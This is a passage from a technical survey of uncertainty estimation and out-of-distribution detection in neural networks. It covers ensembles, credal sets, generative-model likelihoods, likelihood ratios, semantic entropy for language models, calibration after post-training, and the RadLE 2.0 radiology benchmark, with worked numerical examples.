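A limit below 1 can still be very high, as in the column for 0.5. A larger standard deviation lowers the limit but also lowers the confidence at x = 1, where the network has evidence. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the variance of the prior, which users often tune after training.

In every column, confidence is still higher at x = 5 than at the edge of the training data, so low confidence would not identify distant inputs here, as it did not for the original network. A real network has many features, and the variance is largest in directions that the training data hardly constrain. An input with unusual features can therefore get lower confidence than a familiar input, even if the original network was more confident about the unusual one. This reversal is impossible with a single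 feature.

The method suits networks that are already trained, because it requires no retraining and, for two classes, never changes the predicted class. The proof covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues also report good experimental results with more. A last-layer approximation cannot help with feature collapse, because two inputs with the same final features get the same m and v.

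### Credal sets

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible for the same input. The simplest summary is a range of probabilities for each class. In the ensemble table, the range from the lowest to the highest member probability for class 1 is 0.5 to 0.5 for the first input, 0.01 to 0.99 for the second, and 0.99 to 0.99 for the third.

These ranges depend on which members training happened to produce. In *Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) instead use an explicit rule for which models to include. A model is plausible if the probability it gives to all the training labels together is at least α times the highest that any model achieves. This means its total log loss on the training set can exceed the minimum by at most ln(1/α). For α = 0.8 and 50,000 training images, that is 0.22 in total, or about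 0.000004 per image, so these models fit the training data almost equally well.

Earlier work trained a whole ensemble to find such models. Hofman and colleagues reach some of them from a single trained network, one class at a time:

1. Add the same number t to the logit of the chosen class for every training example, and recompute the total training loss.
2. Find the lowest and the highest t for which the loss stays within the allowance.
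3. For a new input, add each of these two numbers to the logit of that class. The two resulting probabilities are the ends of its range.

Hofman and colleagues call this decalibration, because it deliberately makes the probabilities fit worse. They tested it on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The method detected images from other datasets with a slightly lower AUROC than credal methods based on ensembles, which needed around ten trained models. They also applied it to CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images with text, and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Training an ensemble of either would cost far too much for most users.

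However, a range computed this way contains no information about the input beyond its logits. Suppose there are two classes and t can lie between −1 and 1. Every input with a probability of 0.5 gets the range 0.27 to 0.73, whether it is ambiguous or unfamiliar, and every input with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.973 to 0.996. An ensemble can separate the first two inputs in the table, but decalibration applied to the ensemble's average could not. Decalibration probably gets good results on other datasets because the logits already reveal a lot about unrelated images.

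### Ensembles on shifted data

The case for ensembles owes much to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared them with temperature scaling, dropout and several approximate Bayesian methods. The researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The labels stayed the same, so they could still measure accuracy and ECE.

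All the methods became less accurate and less calibrated as the distortion increased. Ensembles of ten networks had the highest accuracy on distorted images, and the lowest ECE when the distortion was strong. Temperature scaling kept ECE low for mild distortions, but ECE rose considerably for stronger ones, as expected for a correction fitted to undistorted images. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five provided most of the benefit, although adding members still helped a little up to 50.

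On MNIST, by contrast, variational inference, which trains a distribution over all the weights, did best on strongly rotated or shifted digits, even though it was the least accurate on ordinary ones. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced the digits with images from an unrelated dataset, most of the methods were still highly confident.

These experiments only show how small networks from 2019 behaved. They also tested mainly the ensembles' averaged predictions, and a better averaged prediction does not prove that the disagreement between members is informative.

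### Agreement far from the data

Ensemble members can agree outside the training data only because they extrapolate in the same way. Take four networks like A, with logit gaps of 1.5x, 1.8x, 2.2x and 2.5x. At x = 1, their probabilities range from 0.82 to 0.92, and the mutual information is 0.008. At x = 5, all four are above 0.999, and the mutual information falls to 0.0001. The logit gaps spread further apart as x grows, but the softmax turns every large gap into a probability near 1.

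Ulmer and Cinà prove a general version of this for ReLU networks. They increase one feature of an input without limit and hold the others fixed. As in the ReLU theorem, the input ends up in a region where each network's logits change linearly with that feature. If no logit has a slope of zero with respect to any feature in that region, every member's probabilities approach fixed values, and so do the variance between members, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information. The result holds for ensembles and for dropout.

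The fixed value can be high. If half the members become certain of one class and half of the other, mutual information settles at 0.69, its maximum for two classes, and the distant input is easy to detect. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it doesn't determine how high the score ends up. Ulmer and Cinà connect that level to how much the members differ. In their experiments on a small synthetic dataset, dropout and an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty. An ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members was mostly free of such regions.

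That fits the Neural Testbed results, where adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member improved the joint predictions. It also helps explain why ordinary ensembles in *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) were usually certain far from the data. Users who expect extreme feature values, as in sensor readings or medical measurements, therefore have more reason to make the members differ from each other than to add more of the same kind.

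### Whether one larger network does as well

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) question in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether disagreement helps even on realistic data. They trained ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on newly collected, corrupted or differently sourced images of the same classes. As expected, ensemble members disagreed more on these images than on the original test sets.

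But individual members were also less certain about the shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared only inputs with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical on familiar and shifted data. The second input in the table of three combines low member uncertainty with high disagreement. This combination was no more common among the shifted images, so it was not a mark of unfamiliar data. On these datasets, someone who already knew the members' uncertainty would have learned almost nothing more about the shift from their disagreement.

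They also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one wider network that performed equally well. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images, and the correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Across a much larger collection of networks, ensembles had about the accuracy and log loss on shifted data that one would predict for a single network with the same results on ordinary data.

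This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium to strong distortion. But doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many weights as a single network. Abe and colleagues matched the wider network to the ensemble by performance, which is a fairer test of whether ensembles have a special advantage. They acknowledge that training such a network is not always easy and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance.

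The larger gap in the evidence is that all the shifted images belonged to known classes. The experiments did not test whether disagreement helps when an animal classifier is shown something outside those classes, such as a bicycle.

Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members should not be treated as samples from a true Bayesian posterior, the distribution over models that weights each by its plausibility given the data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging if the prior is itself learned from the data. Even if this is correct, reinterpreting ensembles does not make their members disagree any more on shifted images.

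### Shrinking disagreement in large networks

Measured disagreement can also disappear when each member is itself a kind of ensemble. On the second input, two networks output 0.99 and two output 0.01. If we pair each 0.99 with a 0.01 and treat each pair as one member, both pairs output 0.5. The mutual information was 0.64 between the four networks, but it is zero between the pairs, because the networks now disagree only within each pair.

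Kirsch showed this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, the mutual information between groups on images of house numbers fell towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined by a modest amount. He nevertheless considers this decline as large as the usual difference between the best methods and simple confidence. This is some evidence that disagreement between single networks is useful on unrelated images, which Abe and colleagues did not test.

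He suspects that a wide network averages over many internal parts in a similar way. To test this, he trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at several widths. Accuracy hardly changed, but mutual information fell as the networks got wider, both on digits and on pictures of clothing. He acknowledges that other explanations are possible.

Lower mutual information did not make detection worse in this experiment. The AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly with width, because mutual information fell for digits too. However, Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found significantly worse detection in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. Either way, a user who replaces a network with a larger one should not keep the old threshold for mutual information, since the same value may now indicate much more unusual disagreement.

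Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by searching inside one wide MNIST network for ten smaller networks that each classified digits well but used different weights. Together they had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks. But their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the self-entropy of the original network, so recovering the disagreement did not by itself improve detection.

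For large pretrained image networks, Kirsch used a simpler method that needs no search. Many of these networks average their features over all parts of an image before classifying it. He removed this step, obtained a separate prediction for each part, and treated the parts as ensemble members. For convolutional networks on a harder version of the ImageNet test set, the mutual information between parts identified unreliable predictions better than the original network's self-entropy did. After temperature scaling, it kept this advantage only among the predictions with the least uncertainty.

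## Generative and language models, whose loss needs no label

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so its loss on a new input can be computed without a label, unlike that of the classifiers discussed so far. If the model gives an input x the density p(x), its loss on x is −ln p(x). A generative model of animal photographs therefore has a loss even on a photograph of a bicycle.

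In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed training a generative model on a classifier's training inputs and rejecting any new input whose loss under that model is too high. Deep generative models later made this practical for images, but the method often fails, and it can fail even if the generative model is exactly right.

### High density and low probability

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, each of the 100 coordinates is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At a distance r from the origin, the loss is

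loss = 50 ln(2π) + r²/2

For samples from this distribution, r² is usually close to 100, the number of coordinates.

| Distance from the origin | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9 |
| 5 | 104.4 |
| 10 (typical sample) | 141.9 |
| 12 | 163.9 |

The loss at the origin is 50 nats lower than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). The density there is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher, yet the chance that a sample lands within a distance of 5 is only about 1 in 10¹⁵. From a distance of 5 to 10, the density falls by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Almost all samples therefore lie in a shell around r = 10. An alarm for high loss would flag a point at a distance of 12 but not the origin, where the loss is lowest.

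Whole datasets can have the same problem. As with a classifier's log loss, the average loss of a model p on data from another distribution q is the entropy of q plus the divergence KL(q‖p).

Suppose the new data come from a narrower Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The divergence is large, at 31.8 nats, but the entropy is only 72.6 nats. The average loss is their sum, 104.4 nats, which is well below the 141.9 nats for the model's own samples. *Resultant* (2024) describes an analysis that uses this split into divergence and entropy to explain why the alarm fails on images.

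### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the alarm on real images. Their main model was Glow, a flow, which turns an image into Gaussian noise through invertible steps and can compute its density exactly. They measured the loss in bits per dimension, which is the loss in bits divided by the number of pixel values:

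| Training data | Loss on its test images | Loss on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers, SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits, MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the first gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model's loss on its training images was 3.39, close to the test loss, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

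The same thing happened with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value from the previous ones, and a variational autoencoder, which estimates the density through a compressed code. Flows trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet also had a lower loss on house numbers than on their own data. Averaging five flows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the lower loss throughout training. When a flow was trained on house numbers instead, its loss was higher on CIFAR-10, as one would hope.

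*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 0.083 when high loss is used to detect house numbers. Using low loss instead would give 0.917, but it would miss random noise, which high loss detects perfectly.

### Why simple images have a low loss

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them, like the narrower Gaussian. For flows that stretch every input by the same factor, an approximation of the log density gives

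average log density of SVHN − average log density of CIFAR-10 ≈ (12.3a² + 6.5b² + 14.5c²) / (2σ²)

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the differences in variance for the three colour channels, and a, b, c and σ depend on the flow. The squares make the result positive for practically any trained flow of this kind, which would explain why an ensemble didn't help. The approximation is crude and assumes equal averages, but it predicted that moving all the pixel values closer to grey would lower the loss, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that it did.

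Serrà and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that simple images are easy to predict. They averaged the pixels of random-noise images in larger and larger blocks, and the loss of a model trained on CIFAR-10 fell as the images became simpler. They then compressed images from many datasets with ordinary file formats such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log density was below −0.9. Compressed size would therefore have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the trained model. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a similar effect of complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

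Both explanations describe which images get a low loss, and they overlap because an image with little variation is usually easy to compress. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that a model's density can peak sharply over a region with few dimensions, which holds almost no probability because it has almost no volume. It proposes accepting an input only if the loss is low and the model's samples could vary in many directions around that input. According to *Resultant*, the fundamental reasons for the failure remain unresolved.

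### Typicality tests

In the Gaussian, the origin has an unusual loss, but it is unusually low. This suggests raising an alarm for any loss far from the average in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the idea into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Compute the model's average loss on its training data, as an estimate of the entropy.
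2. Draw many batches of M inputs from a validation set, and record how far each batch's average loss is from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at a distance that 99% of these batches stay within.
4. Reject a new batch if its average loss is further away than that, whether above or below.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test rejected, using flows:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
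|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because averaging removes most of the variation between individual images. But someone who must judge one prediction has only one input, and a batch of ten helps only if all ten inputs come from the same source.

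The test also fails when unfamiliar data have an ordinary loss, which is possible because very different inputs can have the same loss. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing had nearly the same distribution of losses on pictures of letters as on clothing, and the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 letters. In the Gaussian example, the point (10, 0, 0, …, 0) is at a distance of 10 from the origin, so it has exactly the same loss as a typical sample, although a coordinate ten standard deviations from the mean almost never occurs.

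*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results with another test based on typicality. It concludes that the earlier failures are not clear evidence of a badly fitted model, which agrees with the Gaussian example.

### Likelihood ratios

If simplicity lowers the loss of every image, another remedy is to measure how simple the image is and correct for it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this with a second generative model. They train it on copies of the training data in which they have replaced a random share of the values, typically 10% to 20%. This destroys the shapes of objects but preserves general features such as large dark areas. The score is the difference between the two log densities:

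score = ln p(x) − ln p_background(x)

Suppose the first model, trained on clothing, has a loss of 900 nats on a picture of a shirt but only 500 on a handwritten digit, because the digit has more black background. If the background model's losses are 1,100 and 510, subtracting the first model's losses gives scores of 200 for the shirt and 10 for the digit. The scores correctly rank the shirt as more familiar than the digit.

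In the real experiment on clothing and digits, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, and for CIFAR-10 and house numbers it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. Tuning the background model used other unfamiliar images, so the results depend on having such images.

Ren and colleagues' main application, identifying bacteria from DNA, was harder. Laboratories often encounter uncatalogued species, which a classifier can only assign to known classes. They trained a model on ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using sequences of 250 letters. The loss depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. The ratio reduced this dependence but raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. That was still better than an ensemble of 20 classifiers (0.695) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.525).

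Serrà and colleagues avoid training a second model by using a file compressor as the background. They subtract the compressed size from the loss, both in bits per dimension, so a high score suggests an unfamiliar image. These are the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Flow, loss | Flow, corrected | PixelCNN++, loss | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
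| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

The correction works well on house numbers and traffic signs but much less well on photographs of other everyday objects. Even the AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates its performance, because the comparison uses CIFAR-10's training images as the familiar ones. CIFAR-10's own test images already get an AUROC of 0.618 against those training images, so the score partly detects that the model has not trained on an image.

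### Why a perfect density would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a model that learned the true density would not be enough to determine which inputs are anomalous, because a density depends on how one chooses to describe the input.

Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length between 0 and 1 metre. The probability density over side length is 1 for every square, so none is more unusual than another by that measure. The density over area is 1/(2 × side), which is 5 for a square with 0.1-metre sides and 0.5 for one with 1-metre sides. The larger square now seems ten times as unusual, although the squares and their probabilities are the same.

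In general, an invertible change of description f divides the density at x by the factor by which f stretches the space there. Le Lan and Dinh draw three conclusions from this:

- Under weak assumptions, some description makes the density the same everywhere. Every input then has the same loss, so neither a threshold on the loss nor a typicality test can pick out anything.
- For nearly any ranking of the inputs, some description produces densities that follow it.
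- With two or more dimensions, some description leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of any two chosen points, so an ordinary input and an anomaly can trade places.

They hold that a sound method, given unlimited data, should give the same result under every invertible description of the data. A density threshold cannot meet this standard, but a classifier can, because a picture of a horse still shows a horse when its file format changes.

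Le Lan and Dinh accept that nobody chooses a data representation to mislead an anomaly detector, but point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling all shape pixel values without regard to anomalies. Their result therefore shows that any success in detecting anomalies from pixel densities depends on an assumption about pixels that users rarely state, though it doesn't prove that such densities are useless.

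A likelihood ratio avoids the problem, because a change of description divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But someone has to choose the background distribution, and that choice amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like. Ren and colleagues guess that anomalies resemble the training data with some values replaced.

Le Lan and Dinh also discuss a competing study, which assumes that familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap and therefore concludes that density-based detection fails because of errors in the models. They doubt the assumption, since even slight noise makes two image distributions overlap. The two explanations are compatible in practice, because density-based detection can fail even when the model has no errors, and real models also make errors.

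### Perplexity as a warning sign

Language models are generative models of text. They split a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.92 and the perplexity is 2.5, as if the model had chosen among 2.5 equally likely tokens each time. When the model itself writes the text, the text's perplexity is available immediately.

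Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether high perplexity reveals unfamiliar input. They fine-tuned a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, then gave it other kinds of text. They compared the perplexity of its summaries with a distance between internal features, a variant of the Mahalanobis score:

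| Text to summarise | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that a model can produce with low perplexity whatever the article is about. For an English-to-French translation model, the AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.34 to 0.66 across nine test sets.

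The feature distance uses the average of the model's last-layer features over all the tokens of the summary. It is the distance from this average to the summaries in the training data, minus the distance from this average to summaries the model wrote for general web pages. The subtraction has the same purpose as the background model for images.

A model can produce good output from unfamiliar text. None of the methods reliably flagged legal texts as unfamiliar to the translation model, but the model translated them well, perhaps because they shared many words with its training data. Ren and colleagues therefore also asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four datasets. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones.

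For BBC articles, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for the feature distance. For chat dialogues, the correlation for perplexity fell to 0.068. Over all four datasets together, the correlation was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance, and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. Having both measures is useful because perplexity helps to rank outputs on familiar text, while the distance shows when the text is no longer familiar. The models were small by 2026 standards, and the researchers expected similar results for models like those behind today's chatbots but did not test this.

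### One answer in many wordings

Token loss measures how predictable a wording is, which differs in two ways from how likely the model considers an answer.

Averaging the loss over tokens can hide a high loss on the one token that matters. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 routine words a probability of 0.99 each and the remaining token, a year, a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.13, close to its minimum of 1, even though the model assigned most of the probability to other years.

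Second, the same claim can have many wordings that share its probability. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia in one of these ways:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 0.30 |
| "Canberra." | 0.20 |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra." | 0.20 |
| "Canberra is the capital." | 0.10 |

The most likely wording is wrong, but the wordings that name Canberra have a total probability of 0.70. The entropy is 1.56 over the five wordings but only 0.61 over the two cities, so most of the apparent uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer.

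### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the uncertainty over meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, for example ten, sampling each answer at random according to the model's probabilities.
2. Compare the answers in pairs. A language model judges whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question.
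3. Put two answers in the same group if the implication holds in both directions.
4. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals to sum to one. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the samples.
5. Compute the entropy over the groups.

If seven of ten answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney, the share-based estimate is 0.61. The estimate is zero if all ten have the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten have different meanings.

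The researchers tested this on five sets of questions, covering general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic, with six openly available models. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. For longer texts, they split a passage into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and checked whether new answers to those questions agreed with the claim.

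The method needs no labelled examples, but it multiplies the computation per answer by roughly the number of samples. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen and colleagues train a simple linear model to predict the semantic entropy from the language model's internal features, so only one answer has to be generated. On new kinds of questions, these probes worked better than similar ones trained to predict whether an answer was correct.

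### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy can detect only errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, and they explicitly exclude cases where a model has learned something false and repeats it. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the semantic entropy is zero. An ensemble has the same weakness when all its members have learned to recognise wolves by the snow, and a probe that predicts semantic entropy probably does too.

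In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeats across samples. As models got larger, these consistent errors stayed about as common or increased, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. If this pattern holds for newer models, sampling will detect a shrinking share of the remaining mistakes. All four types of detection method they tried had difficulty with consistent errors. Detection improved when they added the internal features of a second model, because different models often make different consistent errors.

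High semantic entropy can also be harmless. A model asked to name a French city might give ten different answers, all correct. The score doesn't distinguish a question with many good answers from one the model can't answer. A single probability vector for an image has the same ambiguity.

### Confidence after post-training

Language models first learn to predict existing text using the log loss. Because log loss is strictly proper, this training rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then post-train the models on other goals, such as producing answers that people prefer, and these goals can reward something other than accurate probabilities.

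Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to answer A being right and 0.4 to answer B, and training gives one point for a right answer. The model averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 points if it gives each answer at those rates, but 0.6 if it always answers A. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering A towards 1, although the evidence for A is no stronger. This also makes the sampled answers agree, which lowers the semantic entropy.

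In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.7% before post-training to 7.4% after it. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar loss of calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), and a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it. This suggests that their model's probabilities still ranked its answers sensibly but were too extreme.

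A user can also ask the model how confident it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that the confidence post-trained models stated in their answers was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. All these results concern models that are now several generations old. They show that post-training can damage calibration, but they don't show how well calibrated a particular 2026 model is.

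### RadLE 2.0

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released a more recent test of stated confidence, RadLE 2.0 (short for "Radiology's Last Exam"), in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, 16 models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know".

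A right answer with high confidence earns ten points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model scored 758.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to hand to a person. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

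The rankings can differ. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. Another gets 100 right and 40 wrong, also with full confidence, and declines the other 60. It scores 1,000 − 400 = 600, although it made fewer correct diagnoses.

The researchers have announced a full scientific paper with an analysis of the errors, so the details may still change. The score also leaves part of the question about confidence open. If the points gained or lost are proportional to the stated confidence, a model with a probability p of being right gains on average

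stated confidence × (2p − 1)

This expected score is highest at full confidence whenever p is above one half. A model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure would both score best on average by claiming full confidence, so the score, unlike log loss, is not strictly proper. A high total would show that the model can tell the cases it will probably get right from those it will probably get wrong, but a doctor could not take its stated confidence as the chance that a diagnosis is correct.

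## Comparing scores and setting a threshold

A user can compute many scores for the same network, and different scores often mark different inputs as doubtful. Before choosing a score and a threshold, the user has to decide which inputs the score should catch.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

Whether an input is unlike the training data is a different question from whether the prediction is wrong. For example, a classifier trained on photographs can correctly classify a sketch of a dog and misclassify an ordinary photograph.

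Suppose an animal classifier receives these 1,000 images:

| Images | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs like the training data | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Sketches of known animals | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Bicycles | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the 100 sketches and bicycles. These include 52 of the 97 wrong predictions and 48 correct ones, so it misses the 45 wrong predictions on ordinary photographs. A perfect detector of mistakes flags all 97 wrong predictions and nothing else. No detector can be perfect at both tasks, so testing a score on one task shows only part of how it performs on the other.

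People who act on a network's predictions usually need to detect mistakes. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is more useful for noticing that a camera has changed, finding new kinds of data to label, or checking that a guarantee about familiar data still applies.

### A letter shown to a digit classifier

Some methods, including CEDA and outlier exposure, train a network to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar inputs. This is not always the most sensible output. A digit classifier that does this for a handwritten B gives 2 and 8 the same probability, although a B looks much more like an 8.

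Suppose that some handwritten digits look like a B, and 80% of them are 8s. A network that gives 8 a probability of 0.8 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine digits has an average loss of 0.94 on these marks, while a network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.30. But if the writer meant the letter B, all ten answers are wrong, and the probability of 0.8 for 8 does not indicate this.

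One probability vector cannot express both which digit an input is likely to be, assuming it is a digit, and whether that assumption holds. Reporting the class probabilities alongside a separate score for the assumption is clearer. A test that judges a network only by how close its outputs on letters are to equal probabilities would penalise it for a reasonable guess.

### The case against out-of-distribution detection

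*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) objects to the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar ones. A feature distance measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Confidence, self-entropy and energy measure how unsure the network is about which known label to assign. Neither kind of score measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

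In one experiment, an 18-layer network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, an example of feature collapse. The Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

To find the best result that any feature distance could achieve, they also trained a linear classifier on the features that ImageNet-trained networks produced for both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not do this because it would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes.

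Irrelevant features caused further errors. Keeping only the feature directions that worked best for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist dataset. A user therefore cannot choose the right directions without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the network will receive.

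Scores based on logits misclassify both familiar and unfamiliar images. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is unsure about their labels even though the images are familiar. These scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network was also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

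Li and colleagues then tested several proposed remedies:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding a feature distance to confidence | Helped some networks on textures, but gave no clear advantage on other datasets |
| Outlier exposure | Improved detection of most new classes, but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10% |
| An extra class for unknown objects | Worked only for objects similar to the unknown ones in training |
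| Larger networks and more data | Reduced the errors slowly, with over 5% still due to overlapping features in the largest network |

A network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unknown" class. It classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

They also give an example in which a better generative model is a worse detector. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar ones are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 gives a low density to numbers far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is 0.855. If the model's mean moves towards minus infinity, its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. The second model describes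 the familiar data very badly, but it ranks the inputs better because the unfamiliar ones tend to be larger.

### How far the objection reaches

Some of these arguments don't fully support their conclusions. Li and colleagues call the errors of their linear classifier irreducible, but a detector with curved boundaries might separate features that a linear one cannot. The limit also applies only to the features of one network. A second network trained on more classes might easily distinguish dogs from cats.

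Their argument about epistemic uncertainty has a similar gap. They reason that unlimited familiar data would determine the network's parameters, so epistemic uncertainty would vanish even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. This happened in their experiment, which applied a Laplace approximation to a linear last layer. But even unlimited data between −1 and 1 would not distinguish the earlier networks A and B, so they can still disagree outside that range.

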